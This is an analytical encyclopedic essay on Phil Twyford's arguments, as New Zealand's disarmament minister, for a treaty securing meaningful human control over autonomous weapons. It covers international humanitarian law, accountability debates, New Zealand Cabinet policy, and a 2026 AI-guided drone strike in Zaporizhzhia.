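# Phil Twyford's arguments for meaningful human control over lethal force

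## Who Phil Twyford is and what the dispute is about

Phil Twyford (born 1963) is a New Zealand Labour Party politician who served as Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control from November 2020 to February 2023. As minister, he argued for a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call them killer robots. Twyford held that machines must not decide whom to kill, that people must answer for every use of force, and that states should ban weapons too unpredictable to control. Few governments openly defend letting machines make such decisions, but governments disagree about whether the law of war already forbids it, how closely a person has to supervise a weapon, and whether a new treaty is worth having if the major military powers refuse to join.

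Before entering Parliament in 2008, Twyford was a journalist, a trade union organiser and the founding director of the aid charity Oxfam New Zealand. Labour, then in opposition, gave him its disarmament portfolio. He put forward the Depleted Uranium (Prohibition) Bill to ban weapons and armour containing depleted uranium, a dense metal left over from uranium enrichment. The bill failed in June 2012 when MPs split evenly, since a tied vote defeats a bill in New Zealand.

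When Labour returned to government in 2017, Twyford became minister for housing and transport. After the 2020 election, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern dropped him from Cabinet, the group of senior ministers that decides government policy, but kept him as a minister with disarmament among his responsibilities. He therefore had to persuade Cabinet on disarmament policy without being a member.

In *Advocating for peace*, Twyford (2023) wrote that no other country has a disarmament minister and that New Zealand's nuclear-free legislation mandates the role. He called himself "something of a de facto minister for peace", but he was not a pacifist and objected specifically to the use of lethal force without meaningful human control. In the same article, he defended strong, modern armed forces and insisted that disarmament diplomacy needs a realistic understanding of modern warfare.

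### Autonomous weapons and human control

The definition at the head of this section comes from Twyford's policy announcement of November 2021, which the news site Inside Government reproduced. A United Nations special rapporteur, an independent expert who reports to the UN, had used nearly the same words in 2013, and an MP read them out in the British House of Commons that June (Parallel Parliament, 2013).

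Suppose a soldier sends a drone to circle over a valley for an hour and destroy tanks. The drone's sensors detect a vehicle, its software matches the vehicle's shape and heat to a tank's, and the drone dives at it. The soldier chose the valley, the hour and the kind of target, but nobody chose that particular vehicle.

Taken literally, the definition is wide enough to include guns that navies have fitted to ships for decades, which track and fire at incoming missiles on their own once a sailor switches them to automatic. Twyford said in his announcement that the evidence suggested "fully" autonomous weapon systems were not yet on the battlefield. That can only be true if "fully" narrows the definition considerably, and he did not say in the announcement by how much. Two months earlier, Colonel Markus Reisner of the Austrian military academy had described weapons already in use that come close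 to meeting that narrower definition, according to *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2021).

Much of the argument is about the person's role in the decision to strike. With a human in the loop, a drone that finds a vehicle waits for a soldier to approve the strike. With a human on the loop, the drone strikes unless the soldier, who is watching, stops it. Even requiring approval may give the soldier very little control. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, reported a discussion in which all the panellists agreed that having only seconds to approve a target falls short of meaningful control.

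*Where does NZ stand on killer drones?* (2025), a report by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, described an AI system used in Gaza to identify people for soldiers to target. If a person still pulls the trigger, such a system is not an autonomous weapon system under the definition Twyford used. But that person may have little real control over the decision, and a treaty that covered only autonomous weapon systems could fail to address this.

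The phrase "meaningful human control" addresses this problem. Article 36, a British group that works to limit the harm weapons do, brought it into use in 2013, arguing that people must keep such control over each individual attack. The phrase is a demand that people understand, direct and answer for each use of force closely enough that the decision is really theirs. It has no agreed legal definition. When someone at the Austrian conference asked for one, Richard Moyes of Article 36 replied that it was better to gather willing states first and let them work out the meaning as they drafted a treaty. That may be sound diplomacy, but it also means that two governments can endorse the phrase while having quite different weapons in mind.

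### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law limits how the parties to a war may fight, and three of its rules are central to the debate. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out a strike to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the strike if it turns out to be unlawful.

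All of this takes judgment about particular circumstances, and the soldier in the example made his judgment before the drone had encountered any particular vehicle. He does not know if a school bus has pulled up beside the tank. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, told the Austrian conference that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human control but implies it through rules such as distinction and proportionality. She wanted a new framework to spell out the details. A government that dislikes the idea of a treaty can start from the same premise and conclude that existing law is enough.

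States have argued about this in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework treaty to which members add protocols, each on a specific kind of weapon. France and Brazil suggested it as a forum in 2013 because one of its protocols had banned blinding lasers before anyone deployed them. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons dates from 2016 and meets twice a year "to build consensus", in the words of *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a policy page of New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT).

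Under consensus rules, a single state can block a text. CWS, a New Zealand aid agency that wants a ban, describes the effect at one July session in *UN talks on killer robots and nuclear weapons*. Most participating states favoured a legal instrument, but a small group of heavily armed states objected, and the details on how to control the weapons were dropped from the final report.

States can get around the rule by negotiating outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch (2021), a member of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, argued after eight years of inconclusive talks that supporters of a treaty should leave the CCW and negotiate one among themselves, as states had done for antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. Its second choice was the UN General Assembly, where states negotiated the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

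### Where Twyford made his case

New Zealand had no settled policy when Twyford took up the issue. Its officials had for years been "in listening mode", as Human Rights Watch put it, and successive foreign ministers had not decided whether to support new law. Twyford made most of his public case in 2021, while officials were still working out the government's position, so his speeches that year were partly advocacy and partly consultation.

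The first occasion was probably a public discussion at the University of Canterbury on 31 March. The Disarmament Security Centre's *Invitation to Event with Hon Phil Twyford* (2021) advertised talks on subjects from the nuclear ban to autonomous weapons, and he most likely gave his 2021 speech to the centre that day. In April he addressed a symposium of New Zealand and foreign experts.

In late May Twyford lectured at the University of Otago, where the student magazine *Critic* gave him a critical review. Currie (2021), in *Peace-loving Professor Pans Parliamentarian for Lukewarm Take on KILLER ROBOTS*, reported him as saying that the government opposed all autonomous weapons in principle but had to compromise in practice, though there was "a line which shouldn't be crossed". Asked about disarmament at home, Twyford answered that his role was "purely international". Richard Jackson, who directed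 the university's peace and conflict centre, called it disappointing that the government would not discuss moving away from a military model of security. Jackson was objecting to having an army at all, so his complaint does not affect the argument over autonomous weapons. Twyford's admission of a compromise is more revealing, because he made it six months before Cabinet settled the policy.

In August Twyford hosted a "Dialogue on Autonomous Weapons Systems and Human Control" at Parliament, where he warned of warfare "delegated to machines" and cited a recent opinion survey. According to Human Rights Watch, 72 per cent of the 2,000 people polled by Colmar Brunton opposed the use of autonomous weapon systems, including 81 per cent of women and 62 per cent of men. Campaigners welcomed his remarks. *New Zealand could take a global lead in controlling the development of 'killer robots'*, an article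 in The Conversation, was less favourable. It said his statements tended "to waver between bullish and reserved" and noted that New Zealand had still not joined the 30 states formally calling for a ban.

His largest international platform was Austria's online conference of 15–16 September, where he sat on the opening panel with the Austrian foreign minister, the UN's disarmament chief and the vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Acheson and Pytlak, who summarise his remarks and quote only a few phrases, report that he described autonomous weapons as an emerging great moral issue of the time. He contrasted the interests of humanity with those of the great military powers, which were already developing the weapons and would not want to give up the advantage. He also warned of a "new political economy" in which the technology becomes tied to powerful economic and military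 interests, making rules harder to agree later. This argument for acting early does not depend on accepting the moral one.

A Cabinet committee considered Twyford's paper on 16 November, according to the minute in New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). On 30 November he announced that New Zealand would seek a treaty to ban some autonomous weapon systems and regulate others. The policy he announced was Cabinet's, and it is more guarded than some of his speeches. *Advocating for peace*, adapted from a speech at a military base, appeared in January 2023. At the end of that month the new prime minister, Chris Hipkins, took away all his portfolios in a reshuffle.

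### Out of office

After Labour lost the October 2023 election, Hipkins made Twyford the party's spokesperson on disarmament. The new National-led coalition appointed no disarmament minister but kept the policy. MFAT states that Cabinet reaffirmed it in 2024 and that New Zealand still seeks binding prohibitions and regulation. However, a working group of officials and outside experts that the ministry had set up in 2022 stopped meeting.

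On 20 March 2025, RNZ reported Twyford's fullest public comments since leaving office. He called the international process "painfully slow". He said the United States, China, India and Russia did "not want a bar" of rules on military AI, and that the government was doing too little to push back. "If we don't, the consequences for the species could be horrific," he said. Todd McClay, the associate foreign minister, replied that "New Zealand's voice is clear" and that the government was concentrating on the UN and on a US-led political declaration about responsible military use of AI. MFAT conceded "limited progress". Prime Minister Christopher Luxon had just told a conference in India that the world needed new norms to ensure human responsibility in war, so the two parties disagreed more about effort than principle.

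In the same report, Twyford disagreed more sharply with an ally, Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who also wants limits on military AI. Walsh thought the UN was ineffective because states could so easily veto action there. Twyford saw it as the key place to launch the debate, which could then lead to separate treaties that nobody could veto, as had happened with landmines in the 1990s. His position had shifted somewhat since the Austrian conference, where he wanted to give the CCW every possible chance but already praised the landmine treaty as an "extraordinary act of moral leadership".

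The landmine treaty was negotiated outside the CCW, which avoided the veto because objectors could stay away. But the four powers Twyford named have all stayed out of it. Human Rights Watch responds that a strong treaty stigmatises a practice, which can put pressure even on states that never sign. It is uncertain how far that would work for software, which is harder to see and count than mines.

Labour's defence spokesperson, Damien O'Connor, not Twyford, stated the party's position on buying lethal autonomous weapons during the 2026 election campaign. After Ukraine offered to develop military drones jointly with New Zealand, O'Connor said Labour would not support buying such weapons and would back international efforts to ban them, according to News Wire's *Labour rejects Ukraine drone offer, questions $12bn defence plan* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting. Labour would take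 advice from officials on other drones. The pledge would not cover the long-range strike drones, worth up to $300 million, that the government was already planning to buy, because people operate them.

Twyford won the seat of Henderson at the election of 7 November 2026. Henderson was one of three new seats in west Auckland that replaced three old ones, including Te Atatū, which he had represented since 2011. The election left the governing coalition with 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority.

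## Why he said machines must not decide whom to kill

Twyford's moral objection to autonomous weapons takes only a sentence to state. Newsroom, a New Zealand news site, quoted him in August 2021 as calling it "morally unacceptable" to delegate the decision to kill. In a tweet that month, which RNZ (2021) reproduced, he called weapons without human control "unconscionable". His November announcement, as Inside Government printed it, described a future in which machines make that decision as "abhorrent". Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

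1. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.
2. So when such a weapon kills someone, a machine has made the decision to kill.
3. Leaving that decision to a machine is morally unacceptable.
4. Governments should therefore agree on law to prevent it.

Step 2 is open to dispute. At talks in Geneva in August 2021, the United States and Israel denied that autonomy meant delegating life-and-death decisions, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 3* (Acheson, 2021), a campaigner's account of the talks. The United States had argued in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) that machines should help carry out what commanders intend. On this view, a soldier who sends a drone over a valley to destroy tanks has made the decision, and the drone carries it out.

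Yet the United States (2020) also described weapons that select specific targets the operator did not know of when activating them. So the two sides can agree that the soldier decided some things and left others undecided. He leaves little undecided if he sends the drone to hunt tanks in an empty valley. But if he sends it to find enemy fighters in a crowded town, he leaves nearly everything that matters undecided, and it would be odd to say that he decided whom to kill.

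### Wrong in itself, or wrong because of its results?

In step 3, Twyford might mean that delegation is wrong in itself, however well the weapon performs, or that it is wrong because it will lead to dead civilians and uncontrollable wars. If a weapon mistakenly killed half as many civilians as trained soldiers do in the same conditions, someone who objects only to the results should welcome it, while someone who thinks delegation is wrong in itself should still refuse it.

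Twyford's vocabulary suggests that he would refuse, since people do not usually call a weapon abhorrent because its error rate is too high. But the same announcement also included a warning of "legal, ethical and security risks if left unchecked" and a promise to address them without harming defence interests. In the minute recording its decision, New Zealand's Cabinet went further toward treating the problem as one of risk. It accepted some existing autonomous systems, treated risk as something that generally rises with autonomy, and wanted rules partly "to enable the realisation of their potential military benefits". That aim is hard to reconcile with the view that the practice is wrong in itself. Most likely, Twyford held the absolute view but took a risk-based policy to Cabinet, which would fit the compromise he admitted to at Otago.

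The two claims need different support. An objection to results needs evidence about how the weapons perform, and that evidence can go out of date. The American think tank CNAS made this point against campaigners in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), arguing that a ban based on today's technology makes little sense if the technology may improve.

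An objection to delegation itself needs a reason that would still apply if the weapons worked perfectly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offered some in a 2018 ethics paper, excerpted by the Arms Control Association, which raised concerns about the loss of human agency in decisions to use force, the diffusion of moral responsibility and the loss of human dignity. Human Rights Watch likewise argued that killing people on the basis of sensor data violates their dignity. The idea is that a soldier looking at a man through a gunsight can recognise that his death matters and can decline to fire. Software that matches the man to a profile can do neither, so he is killed without anyone having considered whether he should be.

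One objection to Twyford's argument is that ordinary warfare already kills many people whom no one has individually chosen. Artillery crews seldom see the people they kill, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, concedes part of this point in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). He says some modern anti-tank mines can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle and so, in a sense, choose their targets, but he finds it hard to worry much about them. A defender of Twyford could answer that software that identifies enemies replaces human judgement, whereas with a shell the gunners' own side has decided what is at the place they fire on. This seems right, but it counts much more heavily against weapons that identify people as enemies than against those that recognise ships or tanks, and Twyford's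 definition covers both.

### Public conscience and the existing law

Twyford also appealed to public opinion, citing a survey in which 72 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. MFAT had commissioned it to inform the government's policy. Opponents outnumbered supporters in every group by age, sex, ethnicity, region, income and education. With a random sample of 2,000 people, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, so sampling error could not plausibly explain the majority. However, the 72 per cent figure does not show whether people would change their minds if the weapons proved more accurate than soldiers, or if an enemy already had them.

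Opposition abroad was somewhat weaker. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) found that an average of 61 per cent opposed the weapons across 28 countries, with 21 per cent in favour. Campaigners commissioned the online poll of 20,505 adults. The moral objection was more common than concern about technical failure. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), 66 per cent chose the answer that the weapons would "cross a moral line", 53 per cent chose "unaccountable", and 42 per cent chose technical failure. Respondents could evidently choose more than one reason.

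The Martens clause gives opinion of this kind a place in the law of war. It is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Later treaties repeat it, including the CCW in its preamble.

Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal force. On a modest reading, it only stops governments from treating whatever no treaty forbids as permitted. On a broader reading, public revulsion can itself make a weapon unlawful. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan told the Austrian conference that the clause is binding because binding treaties contain it, and that it can guide the interpretation of other rules. But Acheson and Pytlak report that she conceded it might not impose direct obligations on states. She cited the International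 Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which relied on the clause but did not find those weapons unlawful in every circumstance. The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) rejected public conscience as a sufficient ground for a ban, adding that attitudes to technology may change with experience.

Twyford did not invoke the clause in his announcement, and it does not appear in Acheson and Pytlak's summary of his remarks in September. He used the survey as a political argument for making new law. That is the safer use, because the views of 72 per cent of New Zealanders give a New Zealand minister good reason to seek a treaty but are weak evidence that international law already forbids something.

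His predecessor in the disarmament post, Winston Peters, had thought existing law was enough. In a letter to campaigners of 16 April 2019, which Peace Movement Aotearoa quotes, Peters wrote that "international law already sets limits" on such weapons, and that New Zealand would use that law to ensure "there will always be meaningful human control". Peters and Twyford therefore wanted much the same outcome. Whether existing law could achieve it depends on how the ambiguity in step 3 is resolved. If autonomous weapons are a problem because they will kill civilians unlawfully, the rules of distinction and proportionality already address that, and governments could enforce them. If delegation is wrong in itself, those rules may not help, because none of them expressly requires a human to make the decision. Twyford's absolute language therefore supports a treaty better than Cabinet's talk of risk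 does.

### Who answers for a killing?

Twyford's other main argument concerned accountability. Russia held that the officers who operate autonomous weapons can be responsible for what the weapons do. Twyford replied that this "simply doesn't stack up", because humans would not take part in the decision.

Russia's position is stronger than that reply suggests. In its September 2021 paper, submitted after the exchange, Russia placed responsibility on the official who gives the weapon its task and orders its use. That official must understand the system and decide whether using it is appropriate. Russia also held developers and manufacturers responsible for their own decisions. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), the researcher Gerald Mako adds that Russia relies on command responsibility under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of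 war. Those articles require commanders to prevent and punish violations by their forces. A commander who had reason to expect a violation and did nothing feasible to stop it can be guilty too.

A state is also responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation even if nobody can identify the individual at fault. Article 36 of the same protocol requires governments to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it. So both the official who ordered the attack and the state can be held responsible, and the weapon review should have found the problem beforehand.

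Twyford's reply to this is too quick. The human is absent only from the last step. An officer who shells a town without checking who is in it does not know whom the shells will hit, and nobody thinks his ignorance excuses him.

Sparrow had made the argument more carefully in 2007, in a paper called *Killer Robots*. He asked whom we could fairly blame if a highly autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose wrongly, and they cannot foresee everything a learning system will do. The commanding officer sent the weapon out but did not control its choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that a just war requires somebody to answer for such deaths, and concluded that it is wrong to use the weapon if nobody fairly can.

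Marcus Schulzke replied in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armies already deal with subordinates who make their own choices. Soldiers act within limits their superiors set, and the superiors share responsibility for the outcome. Officers and developers who set a machine's limits can share responsibility for what it does in the same way. An officer who releases a weapon whose behaviour he cannot predict is reckless, and we can blame him for that.

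Schulzke's reply deals with many cases, but a machine, unlike a soldier, cannot stand trial for its part in a war crime. Suppose a weapon passes its legal review, works properly for a year, and then attacks a wedding. Neither the officer who launched it nor its designers were reckless. The state can still pay compensation, but no individual seems to deserve punishment. Ordinary weapons malfunction too, so a case like this does not by itself justify a ban. The problem becomes much more serious if armies come to rely on systems that their officers do not understand.

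Article 36, the campaign group, made a similar criticism after the August 2021 talks. It argued that a weapon can operate within a military command structure even if its user cannot understand it in practice, and that the user is then no longer morally accountable for what it does. Twyford needed this version of the accountability argument because the law can always hold an officer responsible, but doing so is fair only if he could foresee and limit what the weapon would do.

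Russia accepts some of this. In its paper, it requires knowledgeable officials and acknowledges that limits on targets, duration and area can make a weapon more predictable. But it rejects outside scrutiny. It leaves the methods of control to each state, considers "meaningful human control" irrelevant to law, and opposes any compulsory common procedure for weapons reviews. In 2024 it pointed out that states need not publish the results. In theory, an accountability system could let the accused army review the weapon, set the standard of control and keep the results secret, but a victim would have little reason to trust it.

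### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

In *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), the United States drew on existing military practice to argue that autonomy could protect civilians, challenging the assumption that it mainly endangers them. In *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva group, American diplomats listed five ways it could do so: munitions that deactivate or destroy themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, better estimates of an attack's effects, automated targeting, and less need to shoot immediately in self-defence. On the last point, a frightened soldier may fire at a car approaching a checkpoint because waiting could get him killed, whereas a robot in his place can wait.

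If these claims are true, refusing autonomous weapons could lead to the deaths of innocent people. Twyford did not discuss that possibility in his announcement. His stated objection was that delegating the decision to kill to machines is abhorrent, which answers the American argument only if such delegation is wrong in itself. Even then, he would have to accept that some civilians might die so that a human could make the decision. If he meant that the results would be bad, he needed evidence, and he gave none in the announcement.

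Twyford could have given a better answer by accepting most of the promised benefits and asking the Americans to show that a machine making the final decision alone saves more lives than a person with the same sensors and software. Of the five American proposals, only automated targeting requires a machine to select and attack a target by itself. A munition can deactivate itself without choosing whom to kill, software can warn an officer about a school, and a soldier at a safe distance can operate the robot at the checkpoint.

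This answer is weakest where jamming cuts the radio link, because an army may then have to choose between an autonomous strike and no strike. Holding back would sometimes be better for civilians, but an army under attack will not always think it can safely do so. Jamming is also one of the main reasons for building these weapons.

Russia also made the accuracy argument, and its 2021 paper listed operators' "ethical, religious or moral values" among the sources of operator error that autonomy could reduce. Some soldiers' values do lead them to commit atrocities, but others refuse to fire on people they believe to be harmless, and using a machine instead would remove that refusal along with the errors.

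Mako tests the Russian claims against the war in Ukraine and finds that AI-assisted drones have not protected civilians. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 per cent more casualties than in 2024. This is evidence against relying on technology to make an army behave lawfully, but it does not show that autonomous weapons are less accurate than soldiers, because people still made the final decisions in the attacks he discusses. In some of the worst attacks, operators deliberately hunted civilians with drones on fibre-optic cables, which let them watch and abort throughout. This is also a problem for Twyford's argument, since human control does not stop an operator who wants to kill civilians.

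### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an onboard AI system had guided the drone without an operator. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) described these as the first deaths Ukraine had documented as caused by such a weapon.

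According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, the drone was a Molniya flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators who examined the wreckage of this and other Molniyas found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian experts said the computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike held terrain images for navigation and code showing what kinds of target it could recognise. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would choose a target, such as a propane tank.

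The evidence is detailed, but it comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and the newspaper did not show the remains of the one that killed the three civilians.

If the account is right, someone in the Russian forces chose the petrol station and launched the drone, and someone decided that it should attack things like propane tanks. The software at most chose which one to hit. The three people who died were near a wall that the drone hit by accident, and it appears that neither a person nor a machine selected them. The weapon fits Twyford's definition of an autonomous weapon system, but this was not quite the killing he described, in which a machine decides that a particular person should die.

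For the same reason, Russia's own rule clearly makes the official who ordered the attack responsible for sending explosives to a petrol station in a city, whichever tank the software picked. Fuel can be a lawful military target, so whether he committed a crime depends on what he knew about the station and the people likely to be there. Sparrow's responsibility gap is narrow here because the human decisions were so specific. It would have been wider if the drone had roamed the city for an hour looking for anything that resembled a military vehicle.

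However, Russia told the UN in 2024 that the control system of an autonomous weapon should allow a human operator or a higher-level control system to intervene, including by shutting it down. A drone with no antenna, and so no radio link, is hard to reconcile with that position. If children had walked up to the pumps after launch, nobody could have called off the attack. And a rule that makes an officer responsible does very little for the victims' families unless someone identifies him and holds him accountable.

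The strike also bears on Twyford's 2021 statement that fully autonomous weapons were apparently not yet on the battlefield. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, called the Molniya fully autonomous. Sparrow doubts that it was, because people had chosen the station and the type of target. He compares the drone to the Harpy, an older Israeli weapon that circles until an air-defence radar switches on and then dives into it.

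That comparison is a problem for Twyford's premise. If the Molniya is fully autonomous, the Harpy probably is too, and his premise was already false when he stated it. If neither is, the premise may hold, but only because "fully" autonomous now describes a weapon that hardly any army would want. In the Cabinet minute, the word applied only to future systems "intended to operate completely outside of human control". Russia's 2024 definition is even narrower. It requires that no operator be involved at all, and it excludes ordnance, which arguably includes any drone that blows itself up on its target. A ban written in those terms would not cover the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia.

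## How much human control he thought was enough

Under the rule that Cabinet adopted in response to Twyford's paper, the test for the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia would be how well the people who launched it could predict and limit what it would do. The test does not depend on whether a weapon is "fully" autonomous.

### The rule of November 2021

Twyford sat on the committee, chaired by Ardern, that took the decision on 16 November 2021. According to New Zealand Cabinet's minute, ministers agreed to pursue a ban on autonomous weapon systems that are "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements". For other autonomous weapon systems, they wanted rules to ensure "sufficient human control or oversight throughout the lifecycle of the weapon system", from design to use. Diplomats call this combination a two-tier approach.

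Ministers started from the same broad definition of autonomous weapons that Twyford used in his announcement. They placed these weapons on a spectrum from "existing acceptable systems" to future ones beyond human control. Because some of the weapons were already acceptable, ministers could not sensibly ban them all. They noted that risk generally rises with autonomy, which is a reason for stricter rules on the more autonomous systems. But the weapons also offered potential military benefits, and New Zealand's close military partners were pursuing them, so a total ban would have drawbacks. Ministers therefore settled on "appropriately nuanced prohibitions, controls and restrictions".

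The part of the argument about risk is weak because a weapon's autonomy doesn't determine how predictable its effects are. A naval gun that shoots down missiles by itself is highly autonomous, yet its crew know fairly well what it will do. A buried mine has almost no autonomy, but nobody can tell who will step on it. Cabinet's final test is better because it uses predictability and control instead of autonomy.

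The test also covers weapons that fail "legal or ethical requirements". The "or" means a treaty could ban a weapon that was lawful but unethical, which allowed for Twyford's view that delegating the decision to kill is wrong in itself. But ministers did not specify any ethical requirements, and the word "sufficiently" leaves open who would judge.

### Why a commander has to be able to predict a weapon

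An officer who sends soldiers into a village can leave some legal judgments to them, because they will see who is there. If he sends an autonomous weapon, he has to make those judgments before he activates it, because no person will make them at the moment of attack. He must be able to foresee roughly what the weapon will do to judge whether it will hit only military targets and whether the civilian harm will be excessive.

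MFAT's *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024) noted that attacking a fighter can become unlawful in a moment, if he is wounded or surrenders. It described proportionality as "in essence a human decision-making process" that involves likely future events as well as present ones, and that programmers cannot easily reduce to code. An officer who cannot judge proportionality will also struggle to know which precautions to take. According to Acheson and Pytlak, Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had made a similar point at the Austrian conference, treating the ability to foresee a weapon's effects as a condition of respecting humanitarian law.

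If existing law already requires all this, it is not obvious what a new ban would add. New Zealand's answer, given by MFAT, is that weapons reviews have no common standards and that testers may be unable to establish how some systems will behave on a given occasion. This is a strong argument for common standards but a weaker one for the ban as Cabinet worded it, because a government that would approve a dubious weapon in its own review could just as easily declare it "sufficiently predictable".

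A weapon can be unpredictable because of its software, its surroundings or the length and breadth of its mission.

Engineers train a machine-learning system on examples instead of writing out its rules, and they often cannot say what it has learned. Software that seems to recognise army trucks may be recognising mud, if most of the army trucks in its training pictures were muddy. More testing helps, but only for conditions that resemble the tests.

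Even a program that its designers understand completely can attack the wrong target in some surroundings. If it attacks any vehicle with tracks and a hot engine, it will attack a bulldozer that arrives to clear rubble. The program has worked as its designers intended, and the remedy is to keep the weapon away from places where bulldozers might turn up.

Both problems get worse when a mission lasts longer or covers a wider area, because the weapon encounters more things and the officer's information gets older. Moyes (2021), in *International law and safeguarding human control*, called for obligations to limit the area and duration of a system's use and to ensure that people understand the system. UNA-UK also calls control over duration and area vital to judging a system's possible effects.

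### A ship's gun and a search of a town

New Zealand already has a weapon at the acceptable end of the spectrum. In answer to an information request, the New Zealand Defence Force (2025) said that the only autonomous weapon system it uses is the Phalanx, a gun that defends some of its navy's ships at close range. Tom Watts writes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament, that the Phalanx defends against missiles automatically and can reportedly track up to six targets at once.

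A ship's captain might switch such a gun to automatic for ten minutes on an empty sea, where it assesses five fast objects. A group of armed drones released by an army might spend six hours searching a town for enemy fighters and assess 2,000 people. This comparison assumes, generously to the drones, that both systems wrongly attack one in every thousand harmless things they assess, and that nearly everything they meet is harmless. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate and n the number of assessments. This is about 0.5 per cent for the ship and about 86 per cent for the town.

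The officer in charge of the drones can predict the total number of wrongful attacks quite well, since he should expect about two. But he does not know whether a drone will fire at a man alone in a field or at one standing outside a school, so he cannot weigh the civilian harm from a particular attack against its military value. The captain's job is much easier because he can check that there are no airliners or fishing boats nearby, and little will change in ten minutes.

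Now suppose that the army sends the same drones down one street, where they assess 20 people. The chance of a mistake falls to about 2 per cent, and an officer who has just watched the street may have a fair idea of who is in it. He still might not know enough to attack lawfully, but the risk has fallen without any change to the software. A ban on unpredictable systems will therefore miss the danger that comes from how armies use them. Most of the protection would have to come from controls on weapons that remain legal.

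### The pause button

Twyford took a stronger line when he said that a "pause button" does not make it acceptable for a machine to kill. A person with a pause button is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", meaning that they can stop the machine but it does not need their approval to attack.

Alistair Knott, a New Zealand AI researcher, criticised this kind of supervision because people are poor at watching automated systems. In the example of the town, the drones assess someone about every eleven seconds for six hours and are wrong about twice. The supervisor has to stay alert through nearly 2,000 correct assessments, notice each mistake, and press the button before the drone fires. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist, told a House of Lords inquiry that control includes awareness of the situation as well as decision-making. By that standard, a tired supervisor may have very little control,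 even with a button to stop the drone.

Cabinet's wording would still permit such an arrangement. Ministers asked for sufficient human control *or* oversight, and a person who watches a weapon and can stop it is exercising a form of oversight. A treaty could define "sufficient" strictly, for instance by requiring that supervisors have enough time and information to intervene. The minute does not require this, so on this point Cabinet's policy was weaker than Twyford's remark.

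Knott's criticism does not by itself show that a person must approve every attack. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces can permissibly use some systems with no human input or oversight at the time of the attack. If supervisors add little safety, armed forces could give them more control or rely instead on limits that people set before launch. Prior limits suit the ship's gun, whose crew may not have time to approve each shot. The empty sea and the short period of use make the gun tolerable, much more than the sailor watching it does. In the town, prior limits would not be enough unless they greatly narrowed the search.

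So Twyford was right that a pause button is not enough in the town, but it is less clear that he could apply the remark everywhere. A gun like the Phalanx is meant to stop missiles, but if one shot down an attacking aircraft with a pilot in it, a machine would have killed a person with only a sailor supervising. Twyford would have had to condemn that use or explain why limits set in advance made it acceptable.

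Twyford seems to have rarely used the phrase "meaningful human control", and he did not define it. It does not appear in the announcement that Inside Government printed, the Cabinet minute, or Acheson and Pytlak's summary of his remarks in September 2021. Peters had used it in his 2019 letter to campaigners. The choice between "meaningful" and "sufficient" could matter, because a government might decide that very little oversight of an extremely reliable weapon was sufficient, but it would be hard to call that meaningful control.

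### Reasons for the compromise

One difficulty was defining the weapons. A broad definition includes the Phalanx, and new technology can make a narrow one obsolete. Twyford acknowledged at the August 2021 event in Parliament that the policy was complex, and Cabinet responded by using a spectrum instead of a sharp boundary.

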